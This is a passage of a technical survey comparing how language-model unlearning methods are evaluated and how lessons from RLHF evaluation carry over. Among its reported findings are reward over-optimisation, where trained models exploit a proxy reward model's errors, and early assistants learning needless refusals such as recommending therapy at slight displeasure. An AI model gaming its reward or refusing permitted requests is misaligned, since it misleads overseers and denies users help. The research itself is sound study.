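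Leakage also grows more slowly than the average rate would suggest. If every question leaked 20.6% of the time under NPO, about 97% of them would have leaked after 16 attempts. The actual figure is 56%, because some questions leak often and others hardly ever. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise the growth with a curve,

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) · k^(−γ)

in which a smaller γ means slower growth. It is 0.223 for NPO and 0.155 for the reference.

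The paper reports that the ranking of methods stays the same across almost all settings, but its table includes an exception. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on the first attempt but more often after 128 attempts. A test that scores only one answer would therefore rank LoUK higher, even though BLUR-NPO is better at resisting persistent attackers.

On MUSE, NPO's ROUGE score rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128. RMU's score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions also rose with k, but repeated attempts are a poor test there because random guessing among four options gives at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. Written answers are better evidence, and RMU still leaked more in those as k grew. NPO scored zero on the written answers because it wrote gibberish.

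### The case against the earlier framework

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that Scholten's group averages leakage over single answers and so misses how the risk grows with repeated attempts. The objection is fair for the ED score but less so for M_bin, because a bound b on the probability that one answer leaks gives a bound of 1 − (1 − b)^k on the probability that at least one of k answers does.

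Unlike leak@k, the bound also accounts for leaks that the sample may have missed. If none of the 200 answers to a question leak, the leak@k estimate for that question is zero for every k. The 95% bound on p is still 1.5%, and a model that leaked at that rate would have an 85% chance of leaking at least once in 128 attempts.

Another objection is that ROUGE misses meaning. This applies to the TOFU experiments, but the framework works with any scoring function h, and the Harry Potter test used keywords instead.

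Their last objection is that the entropy loss makes answers less varied without stopping leaks. In the table, NPO with the entropy loss does slightly worse than NPO alone. However, they trained it with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate they give for NPO and of the rate in the original experiments, and they omit the temperature rule from their description of the method. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the method performs as its inventors used it. PMC, a later method from Scholten and others, did much better at 14.9%, but it scored 0.235 on retained questions, compared with 0.369 for the original model.

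Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a fix called RULE, which samples from the model during unlearning, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains again. On TOFU, it finds those answers with the same questions and judge later used to score it, so its near-zero score may come partly from training for the test. On MUSE, where the training and test questions differed, it lowered leak@128 only from 0.79 to 0.68.

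### What a common protocol has to fix

The first settings to choose are temperature and top-p. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, top-p mattered more than temperature: with p = 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with k even at T = 1. This is expected, because sampling with p = 0.2 always picks the most likely token when its probability is at least 0.2. A protocol could use the deployed product's settings, or T = 1 and p = 1 to expose the model's full distribution, but it needs to use the same settings for unlearned and aligned models.

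The number of answers sampled per question should depend on the claim being tested. To rule out a leak rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 answers per question, all without a leak. For leak@k, k should reflect how many times an attacker could plausibly ask the question.

The judge needs its own test, because scoring each question by the worst of many answers compounds the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never leaks would still appear to leak on 72% of questions after 128 attempts at each. Running the judge on the retrained reference model, or checking a sample of flagged answers by hand, would show how much of the score comes from false alarms.

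A protocol should also specify how many wordings of each question to use. The bounds from Scholten's group apply only to the exact prompt. In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) sample differently worded questions as well as answers, and report more leakage than earlier evaluations found.

Scoring many answers takes a modest amount of computing time for small models. Reisizadeh and colleagues needed 10 minutes to generate 200 answers to each of TOFU's 400 questions with the 1B model and 30 minutes to score them, on Nvidia A40 graphics processors. The 7B model took an hour to answer MUSE's 100 questions 200 times each. Raising the number of answers to 3,000, enough to rule out a 0.1% leak rate, would multiply these times by 15. The TOFU test would then take about ten hours for each model and decoding setting, mostly for scoring.

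## Ranking methods that forget and retain by different amounts

Even a reliable forgetting score isn't enough to rank two methods if one forgets more and the other retains more. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they removed 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. They measured extraction strength on the forgotten authors and on 400 other examples not used in the unlearning. The original model scored 0.83 on both.

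NPO lowered the score to 0.16 on the forgotten authors and 0.69 on the other examples. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original model's, lowered the two scores to 0.03 and 0.27. One method *dominates* another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Neither does here, because gradient ascent forgot more but NPO retained more. RLHF involves a similar tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, and researchers often plot one against the other.

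When methods differ in both forgetting and retention, ranking them requires a rule. Wang and colleagues bring all methods to the same level of retention and compare only how much they forget. Others combine all the measures into one score.

### Mixing the weights until retention matches

The calibration of Wang and colleagues moves each unlearned model part of the way back towards the original. Write θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the unlearned ones. The mixed model has the weights

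θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the unlearned one. The tester looks for the largest α that satisfies

ES(retained data; θ_mix) > τ · ES(retained data; θ₀)

where ES is extraction strength and τ is the share of the original score that has to survive. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5. They want the largest α because each step back towards the original also restores some of what the model had forgotten.

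To find this α, the tester tries 0.5, moves up to 0.75 if the mixed model passes or down to 0.25 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval. The search requires no further training. The tester then measures extraction strength on the forget set, where a lower score is better.

These are the results for the 20 authors:

| | Other examples, before mixing | Forgotten authors, before mixing | Other examples, after mixing | Forgotten authors, after mixing |
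|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent and RMU tied for the most forgetting, and NPO came last. After mixing, NPO was second and RMU was last, because restoring RMU's retained ability brought back nearly everything it had removed. NPO and the KL method are the easiest to compare because both ended at 0.78 on the other examples. The KL method had forgotten more. Gradient difference, for which Wang and colleagues give only calibrated results here, did best, with 0.10 on the forgotten authors and 0.78 on the rest.

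Wang and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent is better than its reputation when it is carefully tuned and combined with a retaining term. Without that term, it removes too much, while NPO tends to stop unlearning too early.

The order changes with the size of the forget set. With two authors to remove, gradient difference again came first, but plain gradient ascent beat NPO by 0.13 to 0.25. With ten authors, the KL method came first and plain gradient ascent last.

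Testing on paraphrased answers can also change how well a method appears to forget. When Wang and colleagues tested methods for removing knowledge of ten authors from Phi-1.5, gradient ascent had the lowest score on the original wording, at 0.30. On paraphrases it scored 0.23, barely below the 0.24 of the model before unlearning, so the model had apparently lost the wording but kept the facts.

### What the mixing assumes

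The search for α works only if both scores fall steadily as α rises. Wang and colleagues plot this for four methods on two models and find it broadly true, but another of their tables is harder to reconcile with it. After NPO removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, the score on those authors was 0.28 at τ = 0.6 and 0.12 at τ = 0.9, so the model required to retain more also forgot more. This can't happen if both scores fall steadily, so either they changed unevenly between the two sets of weights or the runs had different settings.

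In the same table, the ranking of methods for Llama-2-7B changes with τ, although Wang and colleagues state that it stays the same at any threshold. Gradient ascent is third of six methods at τ = 0.6 and last at τ = 0.9. A developer who can accept a 40% loss therefore needs a different ranking from one who can accept only 10%.

The calibration is also less exact than the formula implies. For ten authors, a τ of 0.90 requires every mixed Llama model to score above 0.745 on the other examples. The actual scores range from 0.71 for RMU to 0.78 for gradient ascent, and four of the six methods fall short. This may be because the published search returns the last α it tried, even if that α failed. The error is too small to explain the gap between gradient ascent (0.70 on the forgotten authors) and NPO (0.11), but it could change the order of methods with similar scores.

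Retention here is a single score on examples from the same invented collection. Dorna and colleagues object that this score doesn't show whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forgotten authors. The calibration also has no reference model retrained without the forgotten data, so it always treats less knowledge of that data as better, even below the level such a model would show.

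The model under test is a blend that the developer may never have meant to release. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could release it, since mixing makes even plain gradient ascent usable. But this is an odd way to handle a person's request to delete her data, because mixing moves the weights back towards the ones that contain it.

Mixing weights has no effect when a method leaves them unchanged, as when a filter screens the prompts. In that case θ equals θ₀ and every α gives the same model, so the comparison has to use the answers. In the WMDP test by Thaker and colleagues, a prompt classifier and RMU scored almost the same on hazardous biology, so they can be ranked by retention. The classifier kept far more of the model's virology knowledge.

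The knowledge RMU loses barely affects the overall MMLU score, so such a comparison needs to test a subject close to the forgotten one. It also needs to be repeated on each task, because a method may disturb nearby material on one task but not on another, as NPO did in the 2026 tests by Ataee and Triantafillou.

### How much the tuning decides

Most of these methods have a weight λ on the retaining term, and Wang and colleagues tried eight values of it for each. This is what calibrated Llama-2-7B models still scored on ten forgotten authors, for six of those values:

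| λ | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent with KL penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

In this table, gradient difference ranks first for λ up to 4, the KL method at 10, and NPO from 20 upwards. NPO also ranks first when each method uses its best value of λ.

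Wang and colleagues instead chose one value per method for all sizes of forget set: 2 for gradient difference, 10 for the KL method and 20 for NPO. With these values, the KL method ranked first at 0.10, just ahead of NPO at 0.11, and gradient difference was well behind at 0.34. Their choice is defensible because a developer may not be able to retune for every deletion request, but the ranking then describes the methods under that restriction. Someone who had used the value of 1 that NPO's inventors suggested would have concluded that NPO hardly worked.

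Other settings matter as much. Stopping the KL method after two passes through the data instead of five lowered its score from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised its retention from 0.72 to 0.79. That improvement is several times the gap between the KL method and NPO.

### Eight methods and one aggregate score

Dorna and colleagues rank methods without first equalising how much they forget or retain. They used eight methods to make Llama-3.2 1B forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark, then combined ten metrics into three scores between 0 and 1.

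The *forgetting* score combines four metrics that did well in their audit: extraction strength, exact memorisation, truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. They subtract each from 1, so that higher means more forgotten. The *privacy* score measures how closely the model matches the retrained reference on four membership inference tests. The *retained ability* score combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's verdict on whether answers about the forgotten authors are gibberish, relative to the original model. Within each score, and again across the three, they take the harmonic mean:

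aggregate = 3 / (1/forgetting + 1/privacy + 1/retained ability)

The winner was SimNPO, a variant of NPO that no longer compares the model with the original and corrects for the length of the answer. Its three scores were 0.32, 0.63 and 1.00, so

aggregate = 3 / (3.13 + 1.59 + 1.00) = 0.53

UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the true token. AltPO uses the DPO loss to make the model prefer plausible false answers that it generated itself. IdkNLL teaches the model to answer "I don't know" by ordinary fine-tuning, and IdkDPO does the same with the DPO loss.

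| | Forgetting | Privacy | Retained ability | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
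| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Taking the arithmetic mean of the three published scores moves gradient difference from last place to second, because its 0.97 for forgetting makes up for a privacy score near zero. With the harmonic mean, a single score of 0.06 keeps the aggregate from exceeding 0.16, however good the other two scores are.

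Leaving privacy out moves gradient difference to first place and SimNPO down to sixth. Dorna and colleagues include this second ranking to warn that the choice of rule can produce very different results. They say finding the ideal rule is beyond the scope of their work.

The harmonic mean can also hide how a method fails. AltPO and IdkNLL both score 0.15. AltPO forgot a great deal and ended up far from the reference on the privacy tests, whereas IdkNLL hardly forgot anything. A developer would respond by unlearning less with AltPO and more with IdkNLL.

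Another reason to doubt RMU's second place is that the method removed 39% of the ability the model was meant to retain, nearly twice the 20% that Dorna and colleagues allowed in their audit of metrics. A similar cut-off here would exclude RMU, UNDIAL and, narrowly, gradient difference.

### The reference scores 0.31 for forgetting

The retrained reference scores only 0.31 for forgetting, although its training data never included the 20 authors, because it can still predict much of the wording of an answer, as in the Solheim example. A model without the data would therefore not score 1.00, and gradient difference's score of 0.97 is a sign of damage.

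The aggregate score nevertheless rewards any increase in forgetting. If SimNPO could raise its forgetting from 0.32 to 1.00 and keep its other scores, its aggregate would be 0.84, far above the reference's 0.58. The privacy score is supposed to prevent this, since a model that drifts from the reference should lose points there. Once it is gone, nothing holds the ranking to the reference. By the rule without privacy the reference would score 0.47, and six of the eight methods would beat it. (The published table still shows 0.58 for the reference in that ranking, which is its score with privacy included.)

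One fix would be to score how close a method's forgetting comes to the reference's, for instance by dividing the smaller number by the larger. SimNPO would then get 0.97 for forgetting, UNDIAL 0.87, RMU 0.66 and gradient difference 0.32. In the harmonic mean of all three scores, SimNPO would stay first with 0.83, but UNDIAL (0.66) would overtake RMU (0.58). The reference would score almost exactly 1, as it should.

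This fix needs a retrained reference model, as the privacy score already does. It also makes sense only when the goal is to match that model. A developer who wants a model to output nothing about the target would have no reason to penalise extra forgetting.

### Choosing which run to rank

To compare the methods, Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each and kept the trial with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and retained ability (the last column of the table). They left privacy out of this selection because a real developer has no retrained reference model to measure it with.

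The methods were tuned for one goal and ranked on another. A gentler run of gradient difference might have forgotten less and matched the reference much better on privacy, but tuning would still have selected the run that scored 0.97 for forgetting. The table therefore shows what a developer would get by tuning on the measures they can see and then being tested on others, rather than how well gradient difference can do on all three scores. This is a fair imitation of practice, but it favours methods that are hard to tune too aggressively, whatever their other merits.

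Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard for which metrics should be used for tuning and which for the final comparison. They see no harm in tuning on the forget set, because it is exactly what the developer wants removed. In ordinary machine learning, this would resemble training on the test set.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison. Dorna and colleagues list settings that make 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for gradient difference and IdkNLL. The range of settings probably matters more than these differences in number. For NPO, they tried weights of 1, 2 and 5 on the retaining term. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, NPO did poorly at such low weights and needed 20 or more to do well when unlearning ten authors. The two groups used different models and retaining terms, so this may not hold for Dorna and colleagues'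 runs, but NPO's low rank there could partly be due to their trying no weight above 5.

All these figures come from the preprint, which covers nine methods in the library and ranks eight. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, by Dorna and colleagues, gives the number of methods as 13. The ranking is based on one task and one model with a billion weights, and it has no error bars, so it can't distinguish SimNPO's score of 0.53 from RMU's 0.52.

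### Three kinds of content in one total

Combining results across several tasks requires weighting the tasks as well as the metrics. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues built the *LUME* benchmark from three kinds of text: 393 short stories written by a language model, 405 invented biographies with personal details, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each kind belongs to the forget set. They fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on all the text.

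The tester cuts each document off at a random point in its second half and uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's continuation with the original. The tester also asks short-answer questions and counts exact matches. Running both tests on the forget set and the retain set for each of the three kinds of document gives twelve scores. A membership inference test and MMLU add two more.

The weighting matters even within the twelve. Pooling all the documents would make the Wikipedia biographies 42% of the result, while averaging by kind gives each kind a third. The membership test uses only the Wikipedia biographies, so including it in the total adds no evidence about the invented people, whose addresses and social security numbers are the more sensitive content.

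Zero is also not quite the right target for those people, because a model trained only on the retained biographies could still infer their email addresses. Every invented address is the person's first and last name followed by the same domain, a pattern the model could learn from the retained biographies. Email is one of the five details the questions cover, so a retrained reference might answer up to a fifth of the questions correctly.

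Ramakrishna and colleagues ran four methods on the larger model for ten passes through the data. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the KL method all drove both task scores to zero on all three kinds of text, although gradient difference later regained some of its score on the retained documents. NPO's task scores fell less, and it also lost the least on MMLU. But at the end of the run, the membership test could still detect the biographies NPO was meant to forget, while for the other three methods the test's score fell to chance level. For gradient difference, that score dropped below chance after the seventh pass, a sign of unlearning too much. NPO therefore ranks first or last depending on whether the total gives more weight to ability or to privacy.

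*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. The organisers report that most systems struggled to remove the content completely while keeping the model useful. They explain that they had no retrained reference because making one would require training the model from the beginning. That is true for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in OLMo's original training data. But the stories and invented people were added only in fine-tuning, so a reference for those two kinds would have taken as little compute to make as TOFU's.

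A team from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore came second of 26. Like the calibration by Wang and colleagues, its system combines the weights of two models, here two that had each gone through a specialised unlearning run. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports scores of 0.944 for the tasks and only 0.487 overall. If the overall score is a plain average of the task score, the membership score and MMLU, the last two add up to 0.52. The original model scored about 0.5 on MMLU in LUME's tests, so either the team preserved that score and its membership score was close to zero, or it did well on membership and the model lost most of its general knowledge. A reader can't tell which from the total alone. The team argues that membership inference and ROUGE are not enough to establish that unlearning has succeeded.

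*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports an even higher task score for another entry, 0.964 with the larger model, but also a 46% fall in MMLU. The MMLU score dropped from about 0.5 to roughly 0.27, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Testing retained ability only on nearby material would have missed this damage, just as testing only general knowledge misses RMU's loss in virology.

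## What RLHF papers measure, and what carries over to forgetting

RLHF researchers also have to compare models that gain on one measure and lose on another. They have no equivalent of a retrained reference, because nobody can write down the ideal reply to most requests. Instead, people or a language model compare two answers to the same prompt, or a reward model scores answers one at a time.

### Shared prompts

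*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the RLHF version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions, and no customer appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers also ran public academic tests but considered them a poor guide to real use. Classification and question answering, which such tests favour, made up about 18% of customers' prompts, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%.

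Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two kinds of data at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Other common datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains harmful prompts; UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 rated; and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions.

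Unlearning research can easily use the same prompts as RLHF research. In 2023, Yao and colleagues took harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and normal ones from TruthfulQA. But these datasets don't come with a reference model retrained without the unwanted data, so they suit developers who only want to stop unwanted output. To test removal, RLHF and unlearning methods would have to be evaluated on a shared dataset like TOFU.

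InstructGPT's split by customer also has a counterpart in unlearning. When a forget set is only a sample of the target, some test prompts should come from parts of the target that were not used for unlearning.

### Win rates

The main measure for InstructGPT was the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Hired labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples to follow, the figure fell to 71%. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model the researchers compared against and how well they prompted it.

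The Bradley–Terry model can score whole models as well as single answers. If model A wins a share P of its comparisons with model B, then P = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), and solving for the difference in score gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

so InstructGPT leads plain GPT-3 by ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 points and prompted GPT-3 by 0.895. The examples in the prompt are worth the remaining 0.84 points, and the formula predicts that GPT-3 with them would beat GPT-3 without them about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues multiply such scores by 174 to get Elo ratings like those in chess, which makes InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 about 300 Elo.

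All this assumes that a single number can describe quality. People don't fully agree even on ordinary requests. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and researchers and crowdworkers in Bai et al. agreed only 63% of the time. The assumption is weaker still for unlearning, where one model may leak less and another write better, so the winner depends on what the judge is asked to value.

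### How the judge changes the result

Most papers now use a language model as the judge because human raters are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects results by comparing summaries from a DPO model with summaries from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. When they asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, DPO won 47% of the comparisons. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%, so the added instruction changed the winner. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

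Agreement on individual pairs would not have revealed the error. GPT-4 picked the wrong winner under the simple prompt, yet it agreed with people on 70% of pairs under that prompt and 67% under the other. People agreed with each other on 65%.

Length has an even larger effect. AlpacaEval is a test with 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

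| Answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.1, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9 | 41.9 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Detailed | 64.3 | 51.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The length-controlled figures come from a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

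P(model wins) = σ( model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction )

The "model" term represents general quality, and the "instruction" term represents how hard each request is. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less and less effect. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate.

The correction removes most of the effect, but Claude 2.1 still trails the older GPT-4 by five points in ordinary use and matches it when asked for detail. The correction raises the ranking's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07).

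*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. This would be a serious problem with unlearned models. If a model gives the same short refusal to every question about the target, the regression has to extrapolate how the judge would have treated a longer reply.

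Judges also tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, and answers from their own model family. *BabelJudge* (2026) says that the evidence for these biases comes from scattered studies with incompatible set-ups, much like the evidence on unlearning. A judge's preference for its own answers is particularly hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, the judge may choose them simply because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling answers as the judge's own or another model's also shifts its verdicts.

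Unlearning researchers can use the same remedies by hiding which model wrote each answer and showing every pair in both orders. They can also adapt the test *BabelJudge* uses for its judges, which pairs a good answer with a damaged copy so that the better one is known in advance. For unlearning, the pairs can come from the original model and the retrained reference, because testers know which of them trained on the facts to be forgotten. A judge that can't tell those two models' answers apart shouldn't be used to score unlearned models.

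### Reward that rises while quality falls

A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on, and a language model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold reward.

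The proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d) when picking the best of n answers

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d) under reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β 0.25, picking the best of n would give the highest gold reward at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4 the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it is more than a curve drawn through known points.

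DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods. A length penalty did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

Real RLHF has no gold reward to score against. Bai and colleagues approximated one by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half, then optimising the policy against one model and scoring it with the other. The two models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimisation gave higher scores. The researchers warn that this is not conclusive, because two models trained on the same kind of data can share mistakes.

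The same check would be valuable in unlearning, where developers should tune a method on one forgetting score and judge it on another. RULE is an example of why this is needed, because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained and scored it on TOFU with the same questions and judge. The two scores also have to measure different things. Exact memorisation and extraction strength both compare wording, so a method that disrupts only the wording could score well on both without removing the underlying knowledge.

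Something like over-optimisation already appears in unlearning. In the gradient-ascent run on TOFU, the model matched the retrained reference best at the sixth step, and the match then got worse.

### What reward-model tests predict

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it answers whose ranking is known and counting how often it picks the right one. Recent work casts doubt on whether this predicts how training will turn out. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists nine strong reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. The language models trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these was trained against the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The benchmark was somewhat more useful when the reward models only had to pick the best of several finished answers. In that setting, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score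 also gave the worst result.

In a more dramatic example, *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8B model twice, using two judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, scores kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Better benchmarks have helped only partly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, the highest of the three benchmarks it compared. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do no damage in training. Weighting errors by how harmful they are usually improves the correlation with the trained model's performance, but it can still be weak.

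A similar gap may exist for forgetting scores. Dorna and colleagues tested how well extraction strength separates models that have learned the facts from models that haven't, but they used ordinary training runs, none of which was designed to lower extraction strength. A score that works well there could still fail once a method optimises against it. Testing this would require training against each metric and then checking for the knowledge another way.

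The number of comparisons also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and therefore raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Allowing K to grow beyond roughly log M adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. In their experiments, with a 70B model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, this type of formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

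Most unlearning methods learn from a forget set instead of comparisons, so this rule can't be used to set their KL budget. The retrained reference is a better guide because we can measure its distance from the original model.

### Help, harm and needless refusal

Bai and colleagues kept their helpfulness and harmlessness data separate because the two goals often conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. The team thought a reply such as "I can't answer that" would probably be enough to score very well on harmful prompts, and they expected models to learn this more easily than how to be helpful. Some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure.

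The data collection method contributed to this. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few excellent answers to harmful requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues used a similar pair of scores on TruthfulQA: how often answers were truthful, and how often they were both truthful and informative. A model that always says "I have no comment" does well on the first score but not the second. They also stopped asking labellers whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because that required too much speculation about how someone might use the reply. Instead, they asked more specific questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content.

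Both practices also suit unlearning. Papers should report forgetting and retained ability for the same model at the same settings, and the judge should be given a specific question, such as whether a reply names the town where Mira Solheim was born.

Tests of needless refusal need more adaptation. Testers usually ask harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count the refusals. For unlearning, the harmless questions should be close to the target. Thaker and colleagues did this by putting a virus's name in a wrong answer option and by asking about a forgotten and a retained author together. Testers should also count gibberish, which is just as useless as a refusal to someone with a legitimate question. They should subtract the original model's failure rate so that they don't attribute existing refusals to unlearning.

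Model size may matter as well. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced small models' scores on general tests but maintained or improved those of the 13B and 52B models. They warn against drawing conclusions from small models alone. Many unlearning rankings come from models with about a billion parameters, and larger models may not have the same losses.

### What a preference judge cannot see

The most important limit of preference judging is that the judge is given only text. The harmlessness judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) receives the conversation and one reply, and answers yes or no on whether the reply is harmful. A refusal to explain how to make a toxin gets the same verdict whether or not the model still contains the instructions.

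Preferences can also favour the wrong kind of answer. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on two replies to a request to explain US presidential elections. One reply apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was confident but contained mistakes, including a total of 270 electors when there are 538. The reward model scored the confident reply much higher.

In the Solheim example, the retrained reference's guess of Oslo is the correct target for removal, but a judge has no reason to prefer it. A judge who knows the truth and values accuracy would choose the original model's "Bergen", so a model that has forgotten nothing can get a high win rate.

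Pairwise judging could still test removal if testers showed a judge one answer from the unlearned model and one from the retrained reference, and asked which came from the reference. If the judge can't tell, it will be right about half the time, and with 400 independent questions any score from 45% to 55% is consistent with guessing. A model that always refuses would be easy to spot and would fail. Testers would first have to confirm that the judge can tell the original model's answers from the reference's, since otherwise a score of 50% might only mean that the judge is poor.

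An ordinary win rate of 50% against the reference would be much weaker evidence, because judges can like two answers equally for different reasons.

### Plotting forgetting against KL

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and other methods by plotting reward against KL divergence from the starting model. They trained 22 models with different settings and tested each one every 100 steps. The task was to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier defined success, so the true reward was available. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

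A similar plot for unlearning would be easiest to make on TOFU, where a retrained reference exists. At regular steps, the tester would sample answers from the model and estimate

KL = average of log( P_unlearned(answer) / P_original(answer) )

once for prompts about the forget set and once for retained prompts. The vertical axis would show a forgetting score, and the reference would appear as a point on the same plot.

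The reference's point matters because a model that has forgotten should be some distance from the original. Suppose the original model names Bergen 90% of the time and the reference names it 10% of the time. The KL divergence between the reference and the original is then at least 1.8. A model that never names Bergen but keeps all other answers in their old proportions has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. If a model always gives a fixed refusal that the original gave with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. The refusal leaks less than the reference but is almost eight times as far from the original, so the plot would show that the method had moved the model too far.

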